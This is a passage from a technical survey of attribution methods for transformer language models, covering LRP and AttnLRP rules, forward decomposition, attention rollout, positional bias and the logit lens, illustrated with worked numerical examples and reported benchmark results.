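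Individual shares can be large even when relevance is conserved. If the contributions are 6 and −5.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 4 is split into shares of 240 and −236. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 halves these to 120 and −118, which add up to 2, so $\varepsilon$ absorbs half of the relevance. A bias, a constant that the layer adds to its sum, also absorbs relevance. With a bias of 1, the contributions 6 and −2 give a sum of 5. If the unit's relevance is 5, the inputs receive 6 and −2, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias.

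*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a network made only of linear layers, each input's share equals the effect of removing that input. A transformer also multiplies vectors together, normalizes them and applies softmax inside attention, which are all nonlinear steps.

### AttnLRP's rules for a transformer

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for each of these steps. The simplest case is an activation function, the nonlinear function that a feed-forward network applies to each unit separately. This function has one input and one output, so the input receives all the relevance.

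In attention, the model multiplies each position's value, a vector computed from its hidden representation, by an attention weight and adds up the products. Suppose one dimension of the output is

$$0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times (-8) = 6 - 2 = 4.$$

The linear rule divides a relevance of 4 between the two products as 6 and −2. AttnLRP then gives half of each product's relevance to each factor, so the attention weights receive 3 and −1, as do the values. It applies the same halving to the raw attention scores, which are products of query and key vectors.

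Softmax turns the raw scores $x_i$ into the weights $s_i$. The rule for passing the weights' relevance $R_{s_i}$ back to the raw scores is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big).$$

Raw scores of 1.1 and 0 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weights have relevances of 3 and −1, which total 2. The first raw score receives a relevance of $1.1 \times (3 - 0.75 \times 2) = 1.65$ and the second receives 0, so together they receive 0.35 less than the weights' total.

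Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss deliberately. Softmax would give weights of 0.5 each even if both raw scores were 0, so part of every weight comes from softmax itself and works like a bias. Forcing the total to stay at 2 can also make the calculation unstable. For example, passing the relevance straight through would give −1 to the raw score of 0, and the next step back would then have to divide this −1 among query–key products that add up to 0. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on a question about Mount Everest, the relevances reached $10^{15}$ in size, compared with at most about 4 under their own rule.

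The softmax rule has another weakness, which this argument doesn't address. Adding 1 to both raw scores doesn't change the attention weights, but it changes the relevances from 1.65 and 0 to 3.15 and −1.5. The division between positions therefore depends on a constant that has no effect on the model's output.

AttnLRP holds the size factor in normalization fixed, as direct logit attribution does, and passes relevance back unchanged. Ali and colleagues showed in 2022 that if the real slope were used, a bias term would absorb almost all the relevance, because that slope is nearly zero along the vector's own direction.

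| Step | Who receives the relevance | Is the total conserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or residual addition | Inputs, in proportion to their contributions | Yes, apart from biases and $\varepsilon$ |
| Activation function | Its single input | Yes |
| Attention product | Half to each factor | Yes, apart from $\varepsilon$ |
| Softmax | Raw scores, by slope times value | No |
| Normalization | The same dimension, unchanged | Yes, apart from any added bias |

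Achtibat and colleagues count the relevance that a bias absorbs as preserved, because they treat the bias as an extra unit. This treatment is consistent, but the relevances of the hidden vectors in an early layer still don't add up to the logit, so AttnLRP doesn't strictly satisfy completeness.

An older variant by Ali and colleagues, CP-LRP, avoids the softmax step by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance of an attention product then goes to the value, which conserves the total but leaves none for the queries and keys. If "steep" changed the vector at "bank" so that a head at "was" attended more to "bank", CP-LRP would give that effect no relevance.

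### One backward pass, every hidden vector

LRP computes the relevances in each layer from those in the layer above, so a single backward pass from the logit to the token embeddings produces a relevance for every number in every hidden vector. Adding up the relevances of the 4,096 numbers at one position after one layer gives a signed score for that vector.

The calculation is close to gradient × activation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that both LRP and AttnLRP equal gradient × activation with altered gradients. For example, replacing a product with half of itself plus a constant equal to the other half keeps the output the same but halves the gradient, which reproduces AttnLRP's rule for products. RelP, a method for estimating the results of activation patching, also uses such altered gradients.

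LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, a documentation page for the AttnLRP software, traces one prediction of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Given the text "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", the model continues with "dogs". In the first layers, the start-of-text marker, the end of "cats" and the earlier "dogs" all have noticeable relevance. In later layers, almost all of the relevance is at the last position, which the page interprets as the model having settled on its prediction. The architecture explains at least part of this, since information at other positions has fewer layers left in which to reach the last one. The start marker has negative relevance in later layers. The page suggests that the model uses the marker as a scratch pad, but a negative share alone is weak evidence for that. The page also divides the scores in each layer by the largest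 one, so its heat map doesn't show how much relevance was lost between layers.

Achtibat and colleagues tested relevance scores for hidden units on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. The model continues "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant units for this prediction was unit 3948 in layer 17, which is also active in texts about cold weather. The researchers switched this unit off and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets. The model then produced "Ice bears live in the sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the two changes together affect the output, but not how much the cold-weather unit mattered, because amplifying the sweets unit alone might have produced the same sentence.

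In their larger tests, they scored input tokens. They removed the tokens in two separate runs, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area is better. On next-word prediction in Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP reached 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient × activation 0.18.

### A test on subjects and verbs

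Arras and colleagues collected 29,000 natural sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and used them to compare AttnLRP with other methods. The target score is the logit of the form the model chose minus the logit of the other form. Grammar suggests that a good method should give high scores to the verb's subject, which they identified with an automatic parser. For each of six models, they scored only the sentences that the model got right.

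Besides AttnLRP, they tested LRP with constant attention weights and ALTI-Logit, a method by Ferrando and colleagues. ALTI-Logit starts with direct logit attribution and traces the attention layers' shares back to the input tokens, but not the feed-forward layers' shares. The table gives the proportion of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient norm | Gradient × activation |
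|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 |
| BERT large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 |

Random scores would reach 0.080 on BERT, 0.277 on GPT-2 and 0.241 on Llama. Gradient × activation, which did very well on image classifiers in the previous section, is close to random on GPT-2. AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it does worse than the simpler LRP and ALTI-Logit. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between these models, whose components are mostly similar. The best method on one model family may therefore not be the best on another.

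The sign of the scores was much less informative. When Arras and colleagues predicted that a token belonged to the subject whenever its score was positive, all three division methods did worse than chance.

The test also assumes that the model uses the subject to predict the verb form. A model could predict the right form from another word, such as "these" or "many", and a method that correctly identified that word would lose points. The test therefore measures how well a method's scores match the grammar, which is probably a reasonable guide to what the model uses in most of these sentences but not all.

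### Carrying the parts forward

While LRP works backward from the output, *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forward. It splits each hidden vector into parts that add up to it, then runs the parts through the remaining layers separately. To score input tokens, it starts at the token embeddings, where the vector at "bank" has a single part, which belongs to "bank". After the first attention layer, the vector can also contain a part that came from "steep".

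DePass keeps three things fixed at their values from the model's normal run. Two of these are the size factor in each normalization step and the attention weights. They are the same for all parts, so each part is scaled and moved between positions exactly as the whole vector is. With these two fixed, normalization and attention are linear, so the parts still add up to the whole vector after these steps.

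The activations in the feed-forward network are also fixed, but this still leaves the question of how to divide each unit's output among the parts. If $f$ is the unit's input weight vector and $x_m$ is part $m$, DePass gives that part the fraction

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{f \cdot x_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{f \cdot x_{m'}}}.$$

Suppose two parts contribute 6 and −2 to a unit whose activation is 4. LRP gives them 6 and −2. The formula here gives them about 3.999 and 0.001, so the part that reduced the activation receives a tiny positive share. A part that contributed nothing also gets a positive share, because $e^0 = 1$. Unless the software excludes them, this includes parts from words later in the text, which could not have influenced the vector.

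After the last layer, the dot product of each part with the unembedding vector gives that part's share of the logit. At an earlier layer, one can also measure how much each word contributed to a chosen direction in a hidden vector. Because the parts are still vectors, one can examine what each contains, which a single relevance number does not allow.

Hong and colleagues used DePass to find misleading words. They put false information into prompts and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in hidden vectors. An earlier method, TACS, masks the words whose own hidden vectors the classifier labels untruthful. DePass traces the untruthful direction back to the words it came from and masks those. Both methods masked the same number of words. On questions from the CounterFact dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.6% correctly without the false information and 3.3% with it. Masking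 raised the 3.3% to 16.0% with TACS and 59.2% with DePass.

DePass did better in ten of twelve comparisons across six models and two datasets. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The gap on CounterFact fits the mixing described earlier, since a vector that looks untruthful may have received that content from another position. But the test only requires DePass to rank the right words highly, so it barely tests whether the sizes of the shares are correct.

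Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama 2 13B, using factual sentences and a name-prediction task. Masking the words that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking the top words from six other methods. When the researchers kept only the top words, all the methods performed similarly, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

### Three changes to the machinery

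Carrying a separate part for every word or component through the network becomes expensive when there are many of them. Layer-wise Target Propagation, which Jantsch and colleagues introduced, carries a single vector in the opposite direction. It begins with the unembedding vector of the target token and pulls this back through the frozen layers, which gives an effective target $t_i^{(l)}$ for position $i$ after layer $l$. The score of any hidden vector is then

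$$S\big(x_i^{(l)}\big) = x_i^{(l)} \cdot t_i^{(l)}.$$

This is direct logit attribution with the later layers included. The effective target at "bank" represents the direction in that vector that increases the logit for "eroded" when the rest of the network is linearized around this input.

The method also makes AttnLRP's fixed halves adjustable. Credit can flow back through attention via the values, queries or keys, and Jantsch and colleagues assign these three routes weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP's repeated halving is equivalent to a weight of one half for the values and one quarter each for the queries and keys, before some credit is lost at softmax. Layer-wise Target Propagation uses a similar softmax approximation and loses completeness for the same reason.

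On Llama 3.1 8B, it did better than DePass in all the paper's tests of input tokens. When only the top-ranked words of film reviews were kept, for instance, it scored 99.5 for preserving the prediction, compared with 69.7 for DePass and 85.9 for a random ranking. DePass scored below random here, which suggests that its good performance on short factual prompts may not carry over to long texts. The tests didn't include AttnLRP, which would have been the most informative comparison.

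LXT requires a modified copy of each type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which avoids this by applying rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, to the record of operations that software libraries already keep for computing gradients. That record often lacks the numbers LRP needs. For example, the gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the library doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. When values are missing, DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, continues backwards until it can recover them, and then completes the postponed step. Its rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 types of model, including speech and image models.

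The rule for addition also changes the scores. DynamicLRP divides relevance between the two inputs in proportion to their absolute values. If the inputs are 6 and −2 and the relevance is 4, they receive 3 and 1, so the −2 gets a positive share even though it lowered the sum. The original rule would give them 6 and −2.

The Normalized Relevance Measure is a definition of what such scores measure. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, take as their basic object a walk, which is a route through the network that passes through one unit in each layer. The relevances of all walks add up to 1, though single ones can be negative. The relevance of a set of units is the sum over all walks that pass through it. This makes it possible to score combinations. Suppose units $a_1$ and $a_2$ are in one layer and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the next, with these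 relevances for the walks that connect them:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unit $b_2$ has a relevance of 0, although walks with relevances of −0.25 and 0.25 pass through it. These opposing contributions are visible in the joint scores but not in a score for single units. One can also calculate that 75% of the relevance passing through $b_1$ came through $a_1$.

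Xiong and colleagues argue that scores from different layers are comparable because the scores in each layer add up to 1. They are comparable as fractions of the same total, but units with equal scores don't necessarily affect the output equally. The framework also assumes that relevance is conserved. AttnLRP loses some relevance at softmax, so it would fit only if that relevance were assigned to extra units. Xiong and colleagues demonstrate the framework on VGG16, an image classifier without a residual stream. A transformer would first have to be rewritten as a network without skip connections, which they show is possible in principle.

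### Shares and causes

The methods that give different answers for 6 and −2 all produce shares that add up correctly, so we can't use the total to decide which rule is right. You et al. demonstrate this with the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$, which outputs 24 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, halving the relevance at each product gives shares of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero reduces the output by 24.

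Another experiment compared two small image classifiers with identical weights that multiplied the attention matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, although the classifiers always gave the same output. The scores' correlation with the effects of removing single pixels was about 0.07 for one classifier and −0.07 for the other. Standard attention applies softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error is in an ordinary transformer.

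You et al. used BERT to compare relevance scores with the effects of masking single tokens. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26. They attribute much of the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule, especially in the middle and late layers. That seems plausible, but CP-LRP also assigns all the relevance of an attention product to the value, while AttnLRP assigns it half, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. When they masked many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP on the long ones (6.75 against 6.36).

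A low correlation with removal doesn't prove that a division is wrong either. In the capped sum, LRP gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each, as integrated gradients did, while both removal scores are 0. No division could match those removal scores, because the shares must add up to the output of 1. The even split is still a sensible way to share the credit, but the 0.5 doesn't mean that the output would fall by half without $a$.

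## How scores on hidden representations relate to scores on input words

A model's output can be divided among the input words or among the hidden vectors after some layer. Even when the two sets of scores have the same total, the word "bank" and the hidden vector at its position can have very different scores, because that vector also contains information from other words.

### "River bank" in numbers

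Suppose a text ends in "river bank", and the target score is the logit of "water" minus the logit of "money" for the next word. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model has one attention layer, no feed-forward network and no rescaling. After this layer, the vector at "bank" is a mixture of the two token embeddings:

$$h_{\text{bank}} = 0.6\,x_{\text{bank}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{river}}.$$

Since "bank" is the last position, the target score depends only on this vector. Suppose it is linear, and that the "bank" embedding alone would give −1 (slightly in favour of "money") and the "river" embedding alone +5. The mixture then gives

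$$0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 5 = -0.6 + 2.0 = 1.4,$$

so the model prefers "water". With a baseline of zero, the credit divides like this:

| | Through the vector at "river" | Through the vector at "bank" | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word "river" | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Word "bank" | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Hidden-state score | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 |

The token scores are the row totals and the hidden-state scores are the column totals. Each set adds up to 1.4. But someone who read the hidden-state scores as word scores would wrongly conclude that the word "bank" favoured "water" and that "river" had no influence.

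If the weights change to 0.9 for "bank" and 0.1 for "river", the target score becomes −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, and the model takes "bank" in the financial sense. The token scores show that "river" still favoured "water", but too weakly to outweigh "bank". The hidden-state score of −0.4 doesn't show whether the information from "river" was missing or outweighed. The model prefers "water" only when the weight on "river" is more than one sixth.

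These scores hold the weights fixed. Deleting "river" from the original example would give "bank" all the weight and lower the target score from 1.4 to −1. This drop of 2.4 is larger than the token score of "river", which is 2.0, because "river" also took weight away from "bank".

### Adding up the paths

In a real model, a token's score combines its effect on each hidden vector with that vector's effect on the output. For derivatives, these effects combine by the chain rule, as in conductance, but the terms are grouped by position instead of by hidden unit. The term for position $j$ is the derivative of the target score with respect to the hidden vector $h_j$, multiplied by $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$, where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Adding up the terms and multiplying by the difference between the embedding and its baseline gives a gradient × activation score for the token.

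With several layers, $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ is a sum over the positions in the layers below. The token's score is therefore a sum over paths. Each path consists of one position in every layer and contributes the product of the derivatives along it.

Suppose the "river bank" model has a second layer with the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4. Information from "river" can now reach the last vector in two ways. It can move to "bank" in the first layer and stay there, which gives a weight of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It can also stay at "river" in the first layer and move in the second, which gives 0.4. The total weight is 0.64, so "river" has a token score of 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. "Bank" has the remaining weight of 0.36 and a score of −0.36. The credit at each position changes with depth:

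| | At "river" | At "bank" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | +3.20 | −0.36 | 2.84 |
| After layer 1 | +2.00 | +0.84 | 2.84 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | +2.84 | 2.84 |

All three rows describe one run of one model. The credit moves from "river" to "bank" because the information does.

A method can also keep the individual steps in passing relevance from the output back to the input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts from the difference between two logits and uses AttnLRP to pass relevance back to the token embeddings. It records how much relevance passes between each pair of hidden vectors in neighbouring layers, and the resulting graph shows where the relevance at a position came from.

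### Why multiplying attention weights is only an approximation

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed, gets token scores from the attention weights alone. It averages the weights over all heads in a layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

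$$P = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1, \qquad W_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I).$$

$A_l$ is the table of average attention weights in layer $l$. The entry of $P$ for the last position and token $i$ is again a sum over paths, but each step is a single positive number instead of a matrix of derivatives.

In the one-layer example, suppose "bank" gives attention weights of 0.8 to "river" and 0.2 to itself. Averaging these with the identity matrix gives 0.4 and 0.6, so rollout ranks "bank" above "river", even though "bank" contributed −0.6 to the target score and "river" contributed +2.0. Rollout leaves out the last step, from the hidden vector to the output, so it would give the same scores for any other target word. It also ignores the feed-forward networks and the matrix that each head applies to the vectors it copies, so a head that attends strongly to "river" but adds almost nothing to the residual stream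 counts as much as the head that supplies the sense of "bank".

The fixed half is another source of error. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (2024) reports that treating the existing vector and the attention update as equal contributions greatly overestimates the importance of past tokens, and weights them by their lengths instead. If the existing vector were nine times as long as the update, the share of "river" would fall from 0.4 to 0.08.

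The attention weights aren't always a reliable starting point. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text is sufficiently longer than the dimension of an attention head (64 in the BERT model they studied), infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. In the simplest case, two positions supply identical vectors to a head, and moving weight from one to the other changes the rollout scores but not the output.

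Brunner and colleagues therefore separated the part of the attention weights that affects the output from the part that doesn't. In BERT's middle layers, the markers that separate sentences receive a lot of attention, but this peak disappeared once they removed the part that has no effect. The proof means that a high weight alone isn't evidence of influence. It doesn't make the weights meaningless, because the model does compute one particular set of them.

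Abnar and Zuidema claimed only that rollout is better than raw attention. Rollout's scores correlated more closely with input gradients and with the effects of blanking out tokens.

### How much of "bank" remains in the vector at "bank"

Rollout gives only a rough description of how words mix. Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing directly in BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Their numbers are now of historical interest, since BERT-base is far smaller than current models.

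They first tested token identifiability, meaning whether one can tell from a hidden vector which token it started as. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to input embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding in the same text. This found the right token 93% of the time in the last layer. A map trained on the first layer did worse on later layers, with accuracy below 70% in the last two, so the information about the token remains but changes form.

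This test is easier than it sounds because the map only had to choose among the 26 to 92 tokens in each text. The input embeddings also contained each token's position, which could help identify it. However, Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of the positional information after the third layer, so position is less likely to explain the result.

They then used the derivative of a hidden vector with respect to each input embedding to estimate how much each token contributed. This method, hidden token attribution, gives token $i$ the following share of the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$:

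$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\left\|\partial h_j^l/\partial x_i\right\|}{\sum_k \left\|\partial h_j^l/\partial x_k\right\|}.$$

| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

An equal split would give each token about 2%, so even the last layer's 10.7% is well above that. Nearby tokens contributed the most at every depth, although distant tokens' contributions grew in later layers. A small share is compatible with the 93% success rate, because picking one token out of a few dozen requires little information.

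Hidden token attribution covers only the path from the words to the hidden vector. In the one-layer example, it attributes 60% of the vector to "bank" and 40% to "river". The correct token scores are −0.6 for "bank" and +2.0 for "river", whereas dividing the hidden-state score of 1.4 in those proportions would give +0.84 and +0.56. The proportions are misleading because taking the norm removes the direction of each word's contribution, which determines whether it favours "water" or "money". Computing token scores requires keeping the full derivative until it has been multiplied by the derivative of the output.

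### Token scores from the last layer

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, avoid both derivatives and paths. They apply the model's output layer to the final vector at every position, not just the one the model uses for its prediction. The score of token $i$ is the resulting logit for the predicted class $\hat{y}$, multiplied by the length of the token's embedding:

$$S_i = \|x_i\| \cdot \text{logit}_{\hat{y}}\big(h_i^L\big).$$

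The score uses embedding length because rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings. It also uses the logit because Abbasi and colleagues expect the final vectors of important tokens to resemble the vector that produces the prediction.

The method was tested on classifiers by removing between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop is better. The table shows results for film-review sentiment and for MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

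| Method | Llama 2 7B, sentiment | BERT, sentiment | Llama 2 7B, MultiNLI | BERT, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.361 |
| Gradient × input | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.466 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.393 |
| Final-layer logit alone | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.556 |
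| DecompX | – | 0.574 | – | 0.585 |

On Llama 2, the embedding length added almost nothing to the logit. DecompX, which carries parts forward as DePass does, did better on BERT, but its developers designed it for BERT-like models. NormXLogit is also fast, taking 0.36 seconds for inputs of 512 tokens, compared with 1.79 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for DecompX.

The comparison with gradients is probably not quite fair, because Abbasi and colleagues combined the gradient scores with an unsigned norm, while NormXLogit keeps the sign. With an unsigned norm, a word that strongly opposed the predicted class could rank near the top, even though removing it would raise that class's probability. In the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens, NormXLogit did worse than the gradient methods. Abbasi and colleagues say this is because the tokens it selects depend on their context.

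A more basic problem is that the final vectors at the other positions have no effect on the prediction. In the one-layer example, applying the output layer to each vector gives +5 at "river" and +1.4 at "bank", which is the right ranking. But if the attention weights are 0.9 on "bank" and 0.1 on "river", "river" still gets +5, although it contributes only 0.5 to the target score. It would get +5 even if its attention weight were zero. The method could therefore miss errors in which the model gives too little weight to the word that settles the meaning.

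One of the paper's results fits this objection. Using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, Abbasi and colleagues tested whether the method finds the word that determines a grammatical form, such as "sister" in "The sister of doctors writes". The method matched these words best when it used the logit of the word "plural", which wasn't a candidate answer in any sentence. That logit probably shows which vectors contain information about grammatical number, whether or not the model used that information for its prediction.

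### How long a token's own position matters

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, ask at what depth the vectors at a token's position stop contributing to the output. They use AttnLRP to get the relevance $r_l$ of the vector at that position after each layer $l$. Their measure, Major Relevance Depth, is the first layer by which 95% of the total has accumulated:

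$$\text{MRD} = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{l=1}^{n} r_l \ge 0.95 \sum_{l=1}^{N} r_l\Big\}.$$

Gao and colleagues applied it to Llama models that answered questions about an English passage, with the questions in other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the depth was about 40% of the way through the network for the question and 70% for the passage. They conclude that the model first encodes the question and then retrieves the answer from the passage. The similarity between hidden vectors for English and non-English questions also changed at around these depths, which gives the conclusion some independent support.

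Depth measures roughly when a word's information has moved to other positions, so a low depth doesn't mean that the word was unimportant. In the two-layer example, "river" is by far the more important word, even though the vector at its position has no credit after the last layer.

The exact depth can be sensitive to small amounts of relevance. If a position has a relevance of 1 in each of the first 12 layers and 0 in the other 19, its depth is 12. If the later layers each have a relevance of 0.05 instead, the depth rises to 19. Gao and colleagues also represent the question and the passage by the deepest token in each. A passage has many more tokens than a question, so its maximum depth would tend to be higher even if its typical token were no deeper. This may explain part of the gap between 0.4 and 0.7.

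### Credit that follows position

Scores can also depend heavily on a token's position. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, computed conductance for the hidden vectors of four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that each word they scored appeared at every position in the window. In early layers, the last two positions received about 30–40% of the credit, compared with 20% under an even split. By the final layer, the last position received nearly all of it. The first two positions received over 25% in the early layers of Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, but less in later layers.

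The profiles hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the words (correlation above 0.99). They interpret the growing concentration as a recency bias that increases with depth. At the final layer, however, this concentration is inevitable because the model predicts from the last vector alone. In the two-layer example, all the credit likewise ends up at "bank", although the earlier word "river" matters more. Scores for hidden vectors therefore can't show on their own that a model prefers recent words.

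Rollout instead tends to favor early tokens, because they have more paths to the last position. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) counts 28 paths through a 28-layer model from the token just before the last position, and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. In the "river bank" example, the share of "river" was 0.4 after one layer and 0.64 after two. After 12 layers with the same weights, it would be 0.998.

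*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) traces this drift to causal masking, which prevents words from attending to later words, and finds that relative position encodings partly offset it. Trained models also tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is, and rollout counts all of that attention as influence. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this high attention occurred alongside a hidden vector with an unusually large norm at the first position in early layers.

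Jin and colleagues compared such scores with the effects of replacing single tokens in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, where the measured effects were almost independent of position. Rollout's scores correlated with closeness to the answer at between −0.91 and −0.54, so rollout mostly gave earlier tokens higher scores. They propose using only the strongest path from each token. Each step has a length of 1 divided by its weight, and the token's score is 1 divided by the length of its shortest path. These scores correlated with the replacement effects at 0.52–0.68, close to the 0.59–0.71 agreement between two random replacements of the same token. But the tasks mostly involved copying an answer from the text, and the strongest path from the answer token nearly always reached the last position in one jump. A single path may have more difficulty capturing a word sense that builds up over several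 layers.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, get much better results from rollout by replacing the fixed half with a weight they estimate for each layer:

$$W_l = (1 - \lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A_l.$$

A smaller $\lambda_l$ keeps more information at its current position, which favours recent tokens. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this correction reduced the average distance between rollout's position profile and the measured influence of tokens from 0.62 to 0.09. Ordinary rollout, which fixes $\lambda_l$ at one half, was about as inaccurate as a version that ignored the residual stream. The corrected profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a similar shape from the architecture, in which the last token has a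 direct route through the residual stream and the first tokens gain influence through repeated mixing.

These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues because Herasimchyk and colleagues match the average influence of each position over many texts, while Jin and colleagues rank the tokens within one text. A score could reproduce the average curve exactly without showing that "river" mattered more than its neighbours.

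Some position effects depend on the scoring method. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences with random labels, so no position was informative. They measured how far the positions of the highest-scoring tokens deviated from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of periods and commas, the deviation for the gradient norm was 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first token. For integrated gradients, with the usual multiplication by the input, the deviation was 0.31 on BERT and 0.34 on ModernBERT.

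Kamp and colleagues attribute part of the bias to the methods because the methods disagreed on the same models. That seems right if the goal is to find which token supports a prediction. But a model that has learned nothing useful can still be more sensitive to changes at the first position, and the gradient norm would then measure that sensitivity correctly.

Keeping word positions fixed can reduce these effects when studying word sense. In "The steep bank was" and "The closed bank was", "steep" and "closed" are both the second word, so a difference in their scores is much less likely to come from position alone.

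## Reading a hidden representation as a prediction

A lens decodes a hidden representation into scores over the vocabulary, so that a person can read it as a list of words. Each score measures how strongly the vector points towards a particular word, whereas the earlier scores measure how much a vector contributes to one output.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. To use it on "The steep bank was", one runs the model and saves the vector at "was" after, say, layer 20. One then rescales this vector as the model would rescale the final one and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a logit for every token, which a softmax converts to a probability.

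Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compare this with what the model does. If $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $\Delta_m$ is what a later layer $m$ adds, and $W_U$ is the unembedding, then

$$\text{logits} = \text{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{m>l} \Delta_m\Big)W_U, \qquad \text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{norm}(h_l)\,W_U.$$

The logit lens therefore sets everything the later layers add to zero.

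He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, applied it to Ministral-3-8B on the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". At the final word, "of", the early layers gave unrelated words and fragments such as "Alles" and "disf". The top word was "city" in layers 19 to 24 and "Paris" from layer 25 on, except at layer 32.

The lens decodes a guess at the next word, which limits its use for identifying word sense. At "bank", it may give "was" or "of" even if the vector contains the riverside sense. *Contrastive Projection* avoided this by decoding the difference between the vectors for two uses of "bank", which cancelled out what they shared, and found "slopes" and "doors".

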